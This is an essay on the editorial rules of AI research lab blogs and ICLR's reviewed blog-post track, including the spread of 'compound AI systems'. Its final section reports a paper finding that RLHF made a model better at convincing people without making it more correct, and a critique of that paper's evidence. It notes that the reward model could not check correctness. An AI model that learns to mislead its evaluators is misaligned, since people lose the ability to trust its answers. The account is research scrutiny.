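The post should also be about a recent paper or set of papers. Authors can publish it before the conference where they present the work or within six months afterwards. The editors are willing to extend the six-month limit, but they do not want research more than a year old. A post about a longer line of work can go further back if it includes something recent. Seita's post on Metropolis-Hastings would have met this rule because he published it before the conference, although his preprint was ten months old.

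A paper featured on the BAIR Blog must have passed peer review or be going through it. If no journal or conference has accepted it yet, it must be public on arXiv, and either the professor in charge of the project must approve it for the blog by email or a blog editor must review and approve it. The professor's approval is a weak check because professors usually co-author their students' papers. An editor's review is a better check, though the editor belongs to the same lab.

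Authors write a first draft, preferably in a Google Doc. An editor comments on its structure, clarity, grammar and typos, and the author revises it. One or two rounds are normally enough. The author then converts the text to Markdown and submits it through GitHub for the editors to publish. At BAIR, the editor handles both steps. Authors who want less work can write a short teaser instead of a full post.

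The editors advise authors to use animations rather than still images, and images rather than text. They also ask authors to link to their code or data, write informally, and leave out details that readers can find in the paper. They want the post to make sense at least to people in other branches of AI, "and the more people the better". This goal is more modest than the launch post's, which was to reach people outside the technical community.

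The editors also ask authors not to criticize other research or research organizations, explaining, "We are here to showcase research, not to write opinion pieces." The blog was less strict when it began. One of its first posts, by Abigail See, covered a discussion between Yann LeCun and the Stanford professor Christopher Manning about the future of deep learning and language processing, and would not meet the current requirement for a recent paper.

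### An opinion piece that spread

The Kempner Institute also refuses position and opinion pieces. "The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems", the 2024 BAIR post by Matei Zaharia and ten co-authors, would have been hard to publish at either place because it argued for a view of where AI was heading. It would have had a better chance at NYU, where lab members can write perspective posts, or at Carnegie Mellon, whose blog also accepts perspectives on the field.

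The post's term "compound AI systems" caught on. *What are Compound AI Systems?*, by staff at the software company Databricks, credits the definition to the BAIR Blog, repeats the post's main claim, and lists reasons to build systems with several components. For instance, a small model combined with search methods might give good results at a lower cost than a larger model.

Databricks had a commercial interest in the idea. In the same article, its staff recommend the company's own products, including one that sends different parts of a task to different models and another that monitors the finished system. Customers may need such products more as their systems gain parts. Zaharia worked at Databricks as well as at Berkeley, so the company's praise for the post was not independent.

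The page for the Compound AI Systems Workshop lists both affiliations. The workshop took place in San Francisco on June 13, 2024, less than four months after the post, alongside Databricks' annual conference. Zaharia moderated the panel, and the speakers and panelists came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stanford and elsewhere. Ken Goldberg, who co-wrote two BAIR posts with Seita, gave one of the talks. The workshop had a waiting list.

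Eight of the 29 accepted posters had "compound AI" in their titles. Researchers applying to a workshop with that name had a reason to use the phrase, but many probably also found it a convenient label for their work. The organizers did not mention the BAIR post on the workshop's page. The term, the timing and Zaharia's role make a connection very likely, though the post's influence cannot be separated from that of Zaharia and Databricks.

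### Review inside and outside the lab

Researchers are well placed to explain their own work because they know why they chose a problem, what they tried first and which parts of a method are hard to understand. The Kempner Institute requires at least one of a paper's authors to write the blog post about it, partly to spread new findings quickly and clearly.

The editors are less well placed to judge the work, because they may share a supervisor or an office with the authors, and a successful post helps the whole lab's reputation. At NYU, another member of CILVR reviews each post "lightly", because the aim is to reach more people, not to match the standards of academic publishing. The Kempner Institute also reviews drafts, with a disclaimer that any errors are the authors' own. Readers of a lab blog have more reason to expect a clear account of how a method works than a thorough account of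 its weaknesses, especially at Stanford, where authors also may not criticize competing work.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, took a different approach in 2022, when it began accepting reviewed blog posts as conference contributions. The track's first chairs, who worked at Microsoft, DeepMind and the Montreal institute Mila, explained why in *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*. They argued that competition for places at conferences encourages researchers to oversell their results, that there are too many papers to keep up with, and that reviewing is unreliable. They thought blog posts could help by explaining a paper's main ideas, repeating its experiments or pointing out its faults, but that researchers got little professional credit for writing them.

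The chairs also thought that blogging favored established people. It takes many posts to build a following, and large companies can pay designers and writers to polish their posts. A lab blog partly solves this problem for its own members, since a Berkeley student can write a single BAIR post and reach the blog's existing readers. The chairs wanted to offer something similar to people without a lab or company behind them. They asked for plain Markdown files so that authors would not feel obliged to match the elaborate interactive articles in *Distill*, an online journal whose guidelines mentioned more than 100 hours of work.

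At first, authors had to write about a paper previously published at ICLR that was not their own or from their institution. The chairs recognized that some people might use the track to attack a competitor unfairly, but thought this unlikely because the posts would be public and a bad-faith argument would discredit its author.

ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 sets broader rules. Authors can also write about the effects of AI on society or about ideas that they tried without success. They may discuss a paper from their own institution if they declare the conflict of interest, and reviewers then judge whether the post is critical and objective enough. They may not use a post to advertise past publications by themselves or their lab. That restriction would rule out most companion posts, the BAIR Blog's main type of post.

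The BAIR and ICLR blogs use similar software but use previews differently. BAIR's authors check the preview and approve their own post. For ICLR, authors remove their names and upload the post to a public preview site, where reviewers read it. Reviewers could identify the authors from the file history, but the organizers ask them not to. In *A more open process*, the organizers argue that this is no worse than reviewing a paper already on arXiv under its authors' names.

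The track has grown since its first year, when it accepted 20 of more than 60 submissions (ICLR, 2024). In 2025, it accepted 49 of 96, or about half (ICLR, 2025), while the main conference accepted 32% of papers. The 2026 list has 56 posts (ICLR, 2026).

One of the 2026 posts shows what outside criticism can add. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined a paper from the previous year's conference. They used computers provided by Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Fluri had been an intern. The paper reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, made a model better at convincing people without making it correct more often.

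In one of the paper's tests, the model had to read a story, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. Chandna and colleagues found that the training program cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the answer. The reward model, the program that scored the answers, never received the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was correct. When the three researchers supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50%.

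The critics also published their critique on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The post included a reply from the researchers behind the paper, who wrote that training software commonly shortens texts. They said they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who do not have time to check a long document. This is reasonable to study, but according to the critics the paper did not mention it.

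The critics overstated their case when they wrote that the model's tendency to earn higher scores while becoming less accurate was "entirely due" to the missing information. When they removed the information again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the tendency did not return, so the change of model or another of their adjustments must explain part of the difference. They had also repeated only one of the paper's experiments, without its human judges. ICLR's reviewers accepted the post with the claim still in it.
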